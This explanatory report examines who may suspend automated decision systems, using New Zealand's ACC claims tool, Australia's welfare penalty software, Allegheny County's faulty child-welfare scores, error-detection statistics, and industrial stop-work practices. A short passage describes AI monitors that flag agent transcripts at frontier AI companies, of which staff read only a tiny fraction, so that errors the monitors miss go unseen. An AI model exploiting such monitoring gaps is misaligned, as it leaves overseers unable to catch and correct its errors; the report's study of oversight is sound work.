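# Who may suspend an automated decision system: stopping the system rather than correcting single outputs

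## What is the difference between overriding a decision and suspending the system?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or transactions, or recommends decisions to staff. Public agencies and companies use these systems to assess claims, approve payments and choose whom to investigate. Often a staff member, called a frontline reviewer, checks, approves or acts on the system's individual outputs before they affect anyone.

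An override rejects or changes one output while the system continues to run. A suspension halts the system, or one of its functions, for all cases until someone decides to restart it. Reviewers can usually override outputs but can seldom suspend the system. This becomes a problem when an error is systematic, meaning that it repeats across cases because a rule is wrong or the error rate has risen.

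### New Zealand's claims model

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public accident insurer, pays weekly compensation to injured people who cannot work. In October 2025 it began a trial of an AI tool called HICO ("Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes"). *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes the tool based on internal ACC documents. HICO runs on Anthropic's large language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It scans medical notes, imaging, correspondence with health providers and transcripts of conversations between claimants and case managers, and picks out claims that may no longer qualify. It covers only minor injuries such as sprains and strains.

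In the trial, each flag created a high-priority task for a case manager, who had 72 hours to review the claim before sending it to a clinical advisor. The advisor assessed whether the covered injury was still causing the person's symptoms. A review can lead to no action, extra support, or a stop to the person's payments. ACC calls stopping payments a "suspension", which is unrelated to suspending the tool itself. ACC maintains that HICO only identifies claims for review and makes no recommendations, although during the trial it sorted claims under three labels, including "suspend".

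ACC rolled the tool out in June 2026, and by late November it had flagged about 2,100 claims. According to a deputy chief executive cited by Walton (2026) in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, half of the reviews changed nothing, and the other half led to increased, modified or stopped entitlements. The executive could not say how many reviews led to each of these three outcomes.

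Suppose HICO misreads a scan and flags someone who is still plainly unfit for work. The case manager can read the file, notice the mistake and close the task, so the claimant keeps the payments. This is an override, and it works as long as the case manager notices the mistake. ACC listed over-reliance on the tool among the risks of the rollout. The statute behind the reviews also applies to one claimant at a time. Smith quotes the provision in *Policy and implementation of section 117 (1)*, a request for official information. It says ACC may suspend or cancel an entitlement if it is not satisfied that "a claimant" still qualifies.

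If the case manager finds the same misreading in eight flags in a month and suspects that colleagues are getting it too, closing those eight tasks protects only eight people. Protecting everyone else depends on escalation, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority over the system. ACC's 2023 generative AI policy, which it released with *Your Official Information Act request* (2024), required staff to report any potential incident to management within 24 hours. It assigned follow-up to managers, a technology head, a risk team and internal audit, but did not expressly give any of them the power to halt a tool. The policy also limited generative AI to purposes unrelated to client care, so ACC has presumably since replaced it or made an exception for HICO.

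A later web page, ACC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, requires human oversight "to monitor outputs and intervene if necessary". It lists the boards that must approve a tool before deployment but does not name anyone who can stop one afterwards. Jones (2025), in *Comprehensive Inquiry into the Use, Deployment, Governance, and Future Plans*, asked ACC which committees and roles oversee its AI. In May 2026 the public website hosting the request still listed the answer as long overdue. So the public record does not show who can suspend HICO, or whether a case manager's report could lead to its suspension.

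Somebody at ACC can change the tool. According to Bradley, the first version in the trial flagged roughly 80% of claims for potential suspension of payments, and these turned out to be false positives when people checked them. ACC then adjusted the selection criteria and the prompts, and settled on a third version that flagged about half. Case managers could not have made that correction by closing bad flags, however many they closed, because it required control of the prompts.

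### What overriding leaves untouched

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 4% of them wrong. A reviewer checks 50 of the cases, drawn at random, and corrects every error in that sample. On an average day, the system makes 40 wrong decisions. The reviewer corrects two of them, and the other 38 take effect. After 20 such days, the reviewer has corrected 40 wrong decisions, and 760 still stand.

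If a system makes *N* decisions a day with an error rate of *e*, and a reviewer checks *n* of them, *e* × (*N* − *n*) wrong decisions go through each day even if the reviewer catches every error in the cases checked. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 50 are reviewed, and a faulty update doubles the error rate to 8%, the reviewer corrects four decisions a day and 76 wrong ones go through. The reviewer makes more corrections than before the update, but 95% of errors still escape review.

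Suspension brings *N* down to zero. If someone suspends the system after five days at the original error rate, 190 wrong decisions have taken effect rather than 760. But suspension also holds up the 960 correct decisions the system would have made each day. A fallback process has to handle cases while the system is suspended. If each staff member can decide 50 cases a day by hand, the fallback needs 20 people. With only ten, the backlog grows by 500 cases a day.

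HICO differs from this example because a person is supposed to review every flag, so *n* equals *N* and overrides could in principle catch every wrong one. But a different case manager has to notice the same fault each time. Meanwhile, HICO keeps producing wrong flags, and claimants go through unnecessary reviews. When HICO wrongly passes over a claim, there is no flag for a reviewer to override.

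Some systems give staff no way to override a decision at the step where the error occurs. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss compulsory appointments or tasks by pausing, reducing or cancelling their welfare payments. The law required a person to decide whether to cancel, but iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* quotes the national ombudsman's finding that the software constrained staff from exercising that discretion. Once staff had decided that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, they made no separate decision about cancellation, so judging excuses carefully could not correct the error. The subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* gives the cause: "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

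### The steps from override to withdrawal

Several measures lie between changing one output and scrapping the system. They differ in what happens to new cases and to decisions already made.

| Step | New cases | Decisions already made |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The system continues; the reviewer changes one output | Remain in force |
| Declining to use the tool | The reviewer decides one case without it | Remain in force |
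| Manual handling of a category | Staff decide one type of case; the system decides the rest | Remain in force |
| Pausing new decisions | The system, or one function, stops; the fallback takes over | Remain in force |
| Freezing past effects | Usually paused as well | Penalties, debts or refusals go on hold until someone checks them |
| Permanent withdrawal | Staff or another system take over for good | Need a decision of their own |

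Declining to use a tool means disregarding its output from the start. This is easy with a risk score that a reviewer can choose not to open, but hard with HICO, because its flag is the reason the claim reached the case manager.

Organisations often set up manual handling for a category in advance. Since 2018, ACC has used a separate model to fast-track new claims. The model can only approve claims, and staff assess the complex ones. HICO also excludes serious injuries and sensitive claims. Manual handling can also be a partial remedy once a system is running. If errors cluster in one type of scan, whoever controls the routing can take claims with that type of scan off the tool and let the others continue.

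The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the Australian framework, paused single functions on different dates and left the rest running. It paused cancellations for persistent failures on 4 July 2024 and cancellations for missing a deadline to re-engage on 24 September 2024. In 2025 it paused penalties for becoming unemployed through one's own act on 5 March, payment reductions on 6 March, and one further type of cancellation in July. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews* (2025), payments could still go on hold when people missed their obligations, and resumed when they re-engaged.

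A pause does not help people the system has already harmed. Someone whose payment the system cancelled on 3 July 2024 got no help from the pause that began the next day. DEWR announced a separate review for those people, covering cancellations for persistent failures back to April 2022. Before it restarted two functions on 26 October 2026, DEWR also removed all recorded failures and lifted all active holds on payments for job seekers in three employment programmes. This went further than a freeze, which only keeps the effects of a decision on hold while someone checks it.

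With the restart, DEWR corrected the dates that the software used to calculate the four-week deadline, and fixed the notices that tell people about it. Staff at employment services must now declare that they are satisfied a job seeker really refused work before they put a payment on hold. Four functions remain paused. Welfare advocates opposed the restart. Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, under the rules that are now returning.

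Withdrawal can also be partial. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* set out a plan to remove automated decision-making during 2026 wherever the law requires it. The penalties would remain, but a person would consider each job seeker's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment.

### Four questions about any power to stop

A stop button settles very little by itself. The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, makes the point with an escalator, where the danger is easy to see and anyone present may press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. Perez concludes that stopping is an institutional practice, and asks four questions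 about any arrangement for it:

- What can technically be stopped? This includes where, how fast, and with what harm from the stop itself.
- Who may stop it? The answer should cover the conditions, and whose objections the person can overrule.
- What evidence suffices? A threshold can be anything from a reasonable suspicion to a completed investigation.
- Whose knowledge counts? Some stops need an expert's judgement, while others can rest on what any bystander sees.

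Who may stop a system varies widely. In some industries, workers have stop-work authority, a recognised power to halt a task they believe is unsafe without asking permission. The EU AI Act covers overriding and stopping in separate provisions and divides responsibility among several parties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and the overseer is the person the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system.

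All four questions have at least a partial answer for the Australian framework. The department could pause one type of penalty and leave the others running. Its secretary, Natalie James, personally made most of the decisions to pause. According to DEWR, James described a duty to act urgently on "reasonable concerns" that the system might not be operating lawfully, which is a much lower standard than proof. The relevant knowledge was largely legal. Outside lawyers raised the cancellation error in September 2023, ten months before the first pause, while advising the department on something else. iTnews reports that the error had gone undetected since April 2022.

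Most of these questions remain unanswered for HICO. ACC could presumably stop the flags and go back to choosing claims by hand. When claims were chosen that way, clinical advisors recommended stopping payments in about 15% of reviews, compared with 23.5% with HICO, so suspending the tool might well change how many people lose their payments. ACC has published no threshold for suspending it. The 50% of reviews that changed nothing could be a high error rate or an acceptable result for a tool that only proposes reviews, depending on what ACC counts as a wrong flag.

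Walton reports that ACC has publicly defended itself by saying that humans make all of its decisions. That does not establish whether anyone can suspend the tool. Perez cites a common legal definition under which a human is "in the loop" if that person can intervene in an individual decision. ACC's case managers and clinical advisors meet this definition on every claim they review, and they could still meet it if the tool made the same mistake on every claim.

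## How can a reviewer who sees one case at a time detect a systematic error?

Whether one reviewer can detect a systematic error depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can spot a wrong rule in a single case, but detecting a raised error rate requires counting errors across many cases. A case manager at ACC who finds the same misreading in eight HICO flags has reason to be suspicious, but cannot tell from those files whether eight is unusual.

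### Wrong rules and raised error rates

A wrong rule produces the wrong answer every time it applies. Software may calculate a deadline from the wrong date, as it did in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, or assume that people earned their annual income evenly across the year, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A reviewer who can see the dates in one file and knows the legal deadline can work out the correct answer by hand. If the software's answer differs and the data in the file are right, the rule is wrong and affects everyone in the same situation. Finding out how many people that is requires a search of the whole database, which frontline staff may be unable to run.

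This kind of proof depends on seeing what went into the decision, because a reviewer who sees only the result cannot tell a wrong rule from a typing mistake in one person's file.

A raised error rate leaves no such trace in an individual case. Any system that interprets medical notes or predicts behaviour makes some mistakes. If HICO misreads a scan, that may be one of its ordinary errors or part of an increase that began with last week's update, and the file looks the same either way. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the number of errors with the number expected.

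### How much one reviewer's count can show

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen cases a month, and the system normally gets 2% of cases wrong. The reviewer then expects to find 4 errors a month. A faulty update raises the error rate to 4.5% and the expected number to 9. The actual count varies by chance and approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ errors a month, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors is λ^*k* × exp(−λ) / *k*!. The reviewer treats 9 or more errors in a month as an alarm, and the table gives the chance of finding that many.

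| Error rate | Expected errors in 200 cases | Chance of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 4 | 2% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% |
| 4.5% (after the faulty update) | 9 | 54% |

A reviewer working alone would raise a false alarm about once in four years. After the update, the same reviewer would miss the fault in nearly half of all months and take just under two months on average to raise the alarm.

With 50 reviewers using the same threshold, there is about one false alarm a month, so a manager has little reason to act on a single alarm. But after the faulty update, about 27 of the 50 reviewers would raise the alarm in the same month. Without a fault, five or more would do so only about once in 200 months. A cluster of alarms is therefore strong evidence of a systematic error, provided that all the alarms reach the same person.

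Pooling the counts works better still. Together the 50 reviewers check 10,000 cases a month and expect 200 errors, with a standard deviation of about 14. After the update they find about 450, far more than chance would produce. Even a rise in the error rate to 2.5% would give about 250 errors and stand out within a month.

These figures hold only if errors occur independently of each other, every reviewer gets a similar mix of cases, and the normal error rate is known and steady. A reviewer who handles the hardest claims will pass the threshold more often than the table implies, even if the system has no fault.

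The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If a reviewer notices only half of them, the chance of counting 9 or more after the update falls from 54% to 4%. Lowering the threshold to 6 would keep false alarms at about 2%, but would raise the chance of detecting the fault to only 30%.

Errors can also cluster in one type of case. Suppose one type of scan makes up 5% of cases, and the error rate for that type alone rises from 2% to 12%. Each reviewer sees about ten such scans a month and finds roughly one error, which is unlikely to attract attention. Together, the 50 reviewers see 500 such scans and find about 60 errors, where 10 would be normal. Whoever pools the counts therefore needs to break them down by type of case.

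### Finding a smaller rise with a cumulative-sum chart

If the error rate rises only to 3%, a reviewer who raises the alarm after a month with at least 9 errors has a 15% chance of doing so each month. But a small rise that lasts affects every month's count, and a cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, combines this evidence across months.

Each month the reviewer adds the errors found to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The allowance is set between the normal monthly count and the count the reviewer wants to detect, so here it is 5. In normal months the count averages 4, so the total tends to fall back to zero. At an error rate of 3%, the total rises by about one a month. The reviewer raises the alarm when it reaches 10.

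The following invented counts average about six errors a month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Running total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 11 |

No month has 9 errors, so the single-month threshold never produces an alarm. The running total passes 10 in the ninth month.

The chart also produces few false alarms, about one every eight months among 50 reviewers. Reviewers using a single-month threshold would have to raise it to 11 errors to make false alarms that rare. Each reviewer would then take nearly two years on average to detect a rise to 3%, compared with about ten months using the chart.

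Ten months is still slow. If the 50 reviewers pooled their cases, they would find about 300 errors instead of 200 in the first month. The chart is therefore most useful for a small office with few cases to pool, or for pooled data in which the rise is very small.

All of these methods compare current errors with those from a normal period. If a fault has been present since launch, its errors are already part of what everyone regards as normal.

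### Allegheny County's wrong risk scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child-welfare hotline. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool uses county records to score the family's risk from 1 to 20, and a call worker recommends whether to investigate. In the first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would be removed from home triggered a "mandatory" flag, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

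De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers' decisions during a period when the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some items, so its scores could fail to reflect parts of a family's history. They compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data.

Workers and supervisors overrode 34% of all mandatory flags, and 43% of those that the corrected score would not have triggered. The other 57% of these unwarranted flags still led to an investigation. Workers also made up for many scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% to investigation when the score was too low, and around 30% of the rest. They could compensate for errors in both directions because they had heard the call themselves and could look up the correct information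 in the county's records.

Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that displayed scores were about one point too low on average, and found no evidence that experienced workers compensated better than new ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool.

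Cheng and Chouldechova report that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that call workers were unaware of it. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county confirmed to reporters that the tool had sometimes displayed wrong scores for more than two years. It is less clear how the fault was discovered. De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that this happened some time after the tool was introduced, and do not say who discovered it.

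### Did the overrides serve as a warning?

There is little sign that they did. The gap between 34% and 43% is useful only to someone who already knows which flags were wrong. While the fault lasted, a manager could see only a single override rate, with no long normal period before the fault to compare it with.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that 61% of mandatory flags between December 2016 and November 2018 led to an investigation. It singled out the type of case as another explanation for the overrides: many of the children were older, and the allegations did not strike staff as abuse or neglect. The county was considering stronger measures to make staff follow the tool in very high-risk and very low-risk cases. Its explanation may well be right for most of the overrides, but it shows how easily an organisation can treat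 disagreement with a tool as a problem with its staff.

Many disagreements with the tool were also hard to see, because the most common correction did not look like an override. Most of the wrong scores were too low, and workers did not need a supervisor's approval to investigate a family despite a low score.

Disagreement also did not prove that the tool was wrong. A research team first calculated that the tool alone would have been accurate for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used updated data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and obtained 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. They concluded that the data could not establish which was more accurate.

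The faulty queries were in effect a wrong rule, so a single case might have exposed them. A worker who saw that the tool had counted no earlier referrals, while the county's records listed three, would have had strong evidence of a fault. But the tool displayed only the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs. They also warn that workers might have trusted the inputs and stopped checking the original records.

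### What hides errors from reviewers

Reviewers can count errors only in the cases they receive. AI companies are an extreme example, because AI agents now do much of their technical work and other AI systems monitor those agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, of which staff read about 50. The flags cover only one or two transcripts per thousand. If the monitors fail to recognise a type of error, staff will probably never see it, however carefully they read the 50. Public agencies have the same problem when reviewers see only flagged cases and so miss, for example, the claims that HICO does not flag. Sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases would give at least a rough estimate of what the flags miss.

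Even when a case does reach a reviewer, the output may not reveal the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that AI systems make errors (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026)

 at rates and in patterns that people do not detect by reviewing outputs alone. It therefore calls for supervision while the system is working, as well as checks on the result.

Reviewers also need to learn how their cases turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call workers did not find out what happened to families after making a recommendation, except in rare cases when a child died. Workers who rejected a score therefore didn't usually learn whether they had been right to do so.

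An override without a recorded reason is hard to interpret because the worker may have spotted an error, known something that was missing from the data, or disagreed with the policy behind the tool. The second version of the Allegheny tool, introduced in late 2018, partly addresses this. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), supervisors must justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk case. The county has also added a way for workers to report scores that seem wrong or surprising. These reports are more useful than a count of overrides because they concern the tool rather than the family.

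Staff can hide a system's errors by compensating for them. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin. They describe "repair work", the extra labour caseworkers do to restore processes that a faulty tool has disrupted. This work helps the families, but it can also make the tool appear to function better than it does.

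### Monitoring overrides and inputs

Since a single reviewer sees so little, it makes sense to have someone else monitor the combined results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct or halt single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at combined data over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance.

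The override rate across cases can be a poor measure of errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

Suppose that in a normal month each reviewer in the earlier example rejects about 2 of the 4 wrong outputs and about 20 of the 196 correct ones, or about 22 in all. After the faulty update, the number of errors more than doubles, but each reviewer's overrides rise only to about 23. Someone would have to check which overrides were justified to see the increase in errors.

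A falling override rate is ambiguous too. The system may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped looking closely.

Monitoring a system's inputs avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on reviewers' judgement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits that its original quality checks were insufficient and relied on analysts to spot unusual data by hand. In 2019 it was developing an automated check to alert staff to significant changes in the tool's variables. Comparing live data with the historical records could have revealed an excess of zeros without anyone judging any family's case.

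### Testing reviewers with planted errors

In a planted-error test, an organisation inserts cases it knows to be wrong, records how many the reviewers reject, and removes the cases before they affect anyone. The result helps the organisation interpret the number of errors reviewers find in their ordinary work. If a reviewer catches 44% of planted errors and finds 4 real ones in a month, the true number is probably closer to 9. Repeating the test can also show whether a fall in overrides reflects a better system or less careful review.

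The accuracy of the estimate depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers in which researchers put 100 errors into ten scientific papers. The first set was too easy for the AI models to find, so the test wasn't informative. To make harder errors, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. An agency that plants only obvious errors would overestimate how many real errors its staff catch.

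Reviewers also need enough time to check the facts in each case. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that might contain one wrong financial figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A human reviewer who has time to check only one fact per case faces a similar limit, though the experiment did not involve people.

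*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers' training include cases where the system's output is known to be wrong. It adds that where an organisation measures how many cases its staff complete, overriding an output should not harm a reviewer's career. Reviewers who must meet a quota have a reason to accept outputs they doubt, and if they do, the number of overrides will understate the system's errors.

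## How does stop-work authority function in industry, and do workers use it?

A reviewer with good evidence of a systematic error usually has to persuade someone else to halt the system. On some assembly lines and oil platforms, the worker who notices a problem can begin a stop without asking anyone. Toyota's line-stop cord and the US rule on stop-work authority for offshore oil and gas are two well-documented examples.

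### Toyota's line-stop cord

On a car assembly line, each worker has a fixed time to complete a job before the car reaches the next workstation. A worker who finds a fault or cannot finish in time can pull a cord. The steps below follow Toyota UK's description of its plant in Burnaston, England, and LeanBlog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier.

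1. The worker pulls the cord, which runs the entire length of the line.
2. A signboard called an andon lights up with the number of the workstation, and a sound alerts the team leader.
3. The team leader comes to the workstation while the line keeps moving.
4. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. If they don't, the line stops at the next "fixed position", which is the end of one complete work cycle.
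6. Once they have solved the problem, another pull restarts the line.

After the first pull of the cord, the leader has roughly 5 to 30 seconds to resolve the issue before the line stops. Toyota UK's *Andon* first described this more simply, saying that the alert "automatically halts production". When a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant described it differently, the company replied that both accounts were essentially correct, because the line does stop if nobody can resolve the issue in time.

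Toyota waits until the fixed position to stop the line for several reasons. LeanBlog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives two from the company's booklet: the supervisor gets time to help, and all workstations stay in step when the line halts. Stopping people halfway through a task could also cause new mistakes.

A stop doesn't usually halt the whole factory either. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, the line is divided into segments with small buffers between them, which together hold at most about ten minutes of work. When one segment stops, the next can keep working from the buffer for a while. Restarting still takes time because the workers have to get back in sync, much as cars move off one by one when a traffic light turns green.

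This system depends on help arriving quickly. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce line stops until they have a stable process and team leaders who are free to respond. Without these, workers pull the cord so often that nobody can keep up.

### How often workers pull the cord

Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. When one worker found a seatbelt fitting that would not screw in properly, she pulled the cord, the line stopped, and five colleagues came to help fix it.

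Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, cites a much higher figure of 5,000 pulls a day from the Kentucky plant's virtual tour. With 2,000 vehicles built a day, that would be two and a half pulls per vehicle. The two figures may come from different periods or count different things, but even the lower one means hundreds of pulls a day.

Figures for actual stoppages are harder to find. Miller did not know how often Toyota's lines stopped. According to LeanBlog, workers and team leaders solve most problems before the line reaches the fixed position, so there should be far fewer stoppages than pulls.

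At a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled a similar cord only twice a week, according to the same 2007 article, quoted in LeanBlog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). The article blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker later explained more fully to LeanBlog that Ford had created team leaders to answer the cord, but its finance department compared the plant with another that built similar trucks without team leaders, and warned that it would cut the role unless the role proved its value. Liker believes the arrangement would have worked with more time, but says he cannot prove it.

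Ford's new plant is unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems than Toyota's. A low number of cord pulls, like a low override rate, does not prove that little is going wrong. Pulling the cord immediately draws attention to the worker, while letting a defect pass usually causes problems for someone else later. A supervisor's reaction to a false alarm therefore affects whether the worker will pull the cord again.

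The cord is also best suited to faults that show up at a workstation. In 2010 Toyota faced a defect that could make accelerator pedals stick in customers' cars. Its president, Akio Toyoda, temporarily halted production of eight models at five North American plants. The Systems Thinker quotes him describing this as pulling the andon cord for the whole company. A worker has no reason to pull the real cord over a pedal that works normally when fitted and sticks only later. Toyota needed information from outside the factory to recognise the problem, and its most senior manager had to decide to stop production across several plants.

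### The US offshore rule

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill. In 2013 the US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, issued *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, a rule that requires companies to include stop-work authority in their safety management systems. The rule strengthened an earlier one from 2010 and also called for more employee participation and for audits by accredited outsiders, according to Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II*.

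A company can give its workers the right to stop work even when the law does not require it, so the new rule does not imply that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon lacked that right. Workers who have the right might not use it.

The main provision, *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies to give all personnel the "responsibility and authority" to stop work that creates an imminent risk or danger, or to decline a task for the same reason. Imminent risk or danger covers anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker does not have to prove that an accident would otherwise happen, but a risk only to production or equipment is not enough.

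Anyone may stop the work, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" may decide to resume it. Each facility must have such a person, and OSHAcademy's *Ultimate Work Authority Requirements* describes this authority as the power to make the final decision to stop work or take other action. According to OSHAcademy's training material on the rule, this person must determine that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists" before work resumes, and someone should record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

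Suppose a crew member sees what looks like a damaged lifting cable and stops a crane. If an inspection finds only surface dirt, the holder of ultimate work authority can let the crane restart immediately. If the cable is damaged, the crew has to replace it or otherwise remove the danger. The crew member was entitled to stop the crane in either case, because the rule requires a reasonable expectation of harm rather than a correct diagnosis.

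The company's procedures must also let people stop work "without fear of reprisal". Workers should learn the procedures at orientation and review them at safety meetings. The Code of Federal Regulations separately requires an employee participation plan and a way to report unsafe conditions. These measures give workers some support, but a supervisor may still resent an expensive delay.

Stop-work authority can also burden workers. If every worker is responsible for stopping dangerous work, then after an accident a company may blame those who carried on. In Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, Eric Bertolet, a safety manager who supports such policies, warns that they can shift responsibility inappropriately. He argues that employers should provide safe work rather than rely on employees to refuse unsafe work.

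### Refusing work and stopping other people's work

A legal right to refuse dangerous work is narrower than stop-work authority. Safety+Health explains that US workers may refuse dangerous tasks and that the law protects them from retaliation if they do. They do not have the same protection when they stop someone else's work.

If a worker refuses to enter a trench because its walls look unstable, that worker stays safe, but a colleague may agree to go in instead. Stop-work authority would let the worker keep everyone out until someone had inspected the walls. The offshore rule allows personnel both to decline a task and to stop work. Bertolet argues that after any stop, the employer should look for the cause of the hazard rather than bring in a more willing worker.

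A frontline reviewer would refuse work by declining to use a tool or to approve its output. This has much the same limit as an override, because it protects only the people whose cases that reviewer handles.

### Do workers stop unsafe work?

Workers may not use stop-work authority even when their workplace has a policy granting it. Safety+Health reports on a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment or being shunned by colleagues. Others knew that another department would have to work faster to make up for the delay.

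The poll covers many industries, but respondents said what they would do, which may differ from what they do. The article does not explain how the firm chose the workers. The poll is stronger evidence that workers can be reluctant to stop work even when a policy allows it than it is of how often they ignore danger.

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping work depended on procedures, technical conditions and the people around the worker, as well as the individual's willingness to stop. The participants had workplace experience, but the researchers relied on what they said in groups and did not observe their decisions.

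The same study found some support for formal policies. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports that Weber and colleagues' participants could cite a policy as their reason for stopping, which made the decision easier to defend. Support from managers and teammates also helped. Workers could find it harder to stop if they feared the reaction, doubted that others would believe them, or felt insecure in their jobs.

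### When stopping is part of ordinary work

Havinga and colleagues studied what workers did in practice. A researcher spent three months at a water utility and, for this part of the study, went out with six repair crews, ten operators in total, who fixed leaks and burst pipes, sometimes next to traffic or in deep holes. The study also used interviews with supervisors and safety staff.

The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew considered or decided on leaving a job unfinished at the originally assigned time, or having a different crew finish it. By this definition, stopping was common. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half the observed jobs. Crews of two did so less often, but still more than once a week on average.

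Most of these decisions caused no argument. A crew told the dispatchers what the job needed, and the dispatchers sent another crew with better tools, more people or more time left in its shift. Crews also postponed work that would have cut off many customers' water around dinner time. They did not have to prove the job was dangerous, and nobody expected them to finish every job they received.

Operators usually saw this as finding the best way to complete the job, even when the new arrangement was also safer. Sometimes they changed the plan and carried on. One crew was looking for a blockage with older equipment that might have damaged the pipes around a house. They considered handing the job to a team with newer equipment, but found a way to reduce the risk and kept working.

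Formal procedures had less direct influence. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor, where the crew needed a railway observer. The operator already knew the rule and called the dispatchers without opening the checklist. The crew had a clear reason to wait, because an observer could make the next attempt safer.

Other checklist items gave crews no such reason. All but one of the crews said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked it anyway, while others left it blank or put a cross. Handing the job over would not have helped, because the next crew would have had the same equipment and checklist.

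Crews could easily stop when another crew could do the job under better conditions, but they had little reason to stop for a systematic problem that affected every crew. A reviewer who passes a case to a colleague who uses the same faulty tool has the same difficulty.

Havinga and colleagues therefore suggest giving workers other ways to complete a job, such as calling in a specialist team, and making handovers part of ordinary training. A worker who can arrange a better alternative has less need to challenge a supervisor or declare an emergency.

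The study covers only one organisation, and local supervisors arranged which teams the researcher visited. Its broad definition of stopping includes decisions that had little to do with danger, such as leaving a long job because a shift was about to end. The results show that workers can hand over jobs routinely, but not how often they stop when they are afraid and a manager wants them to continue.

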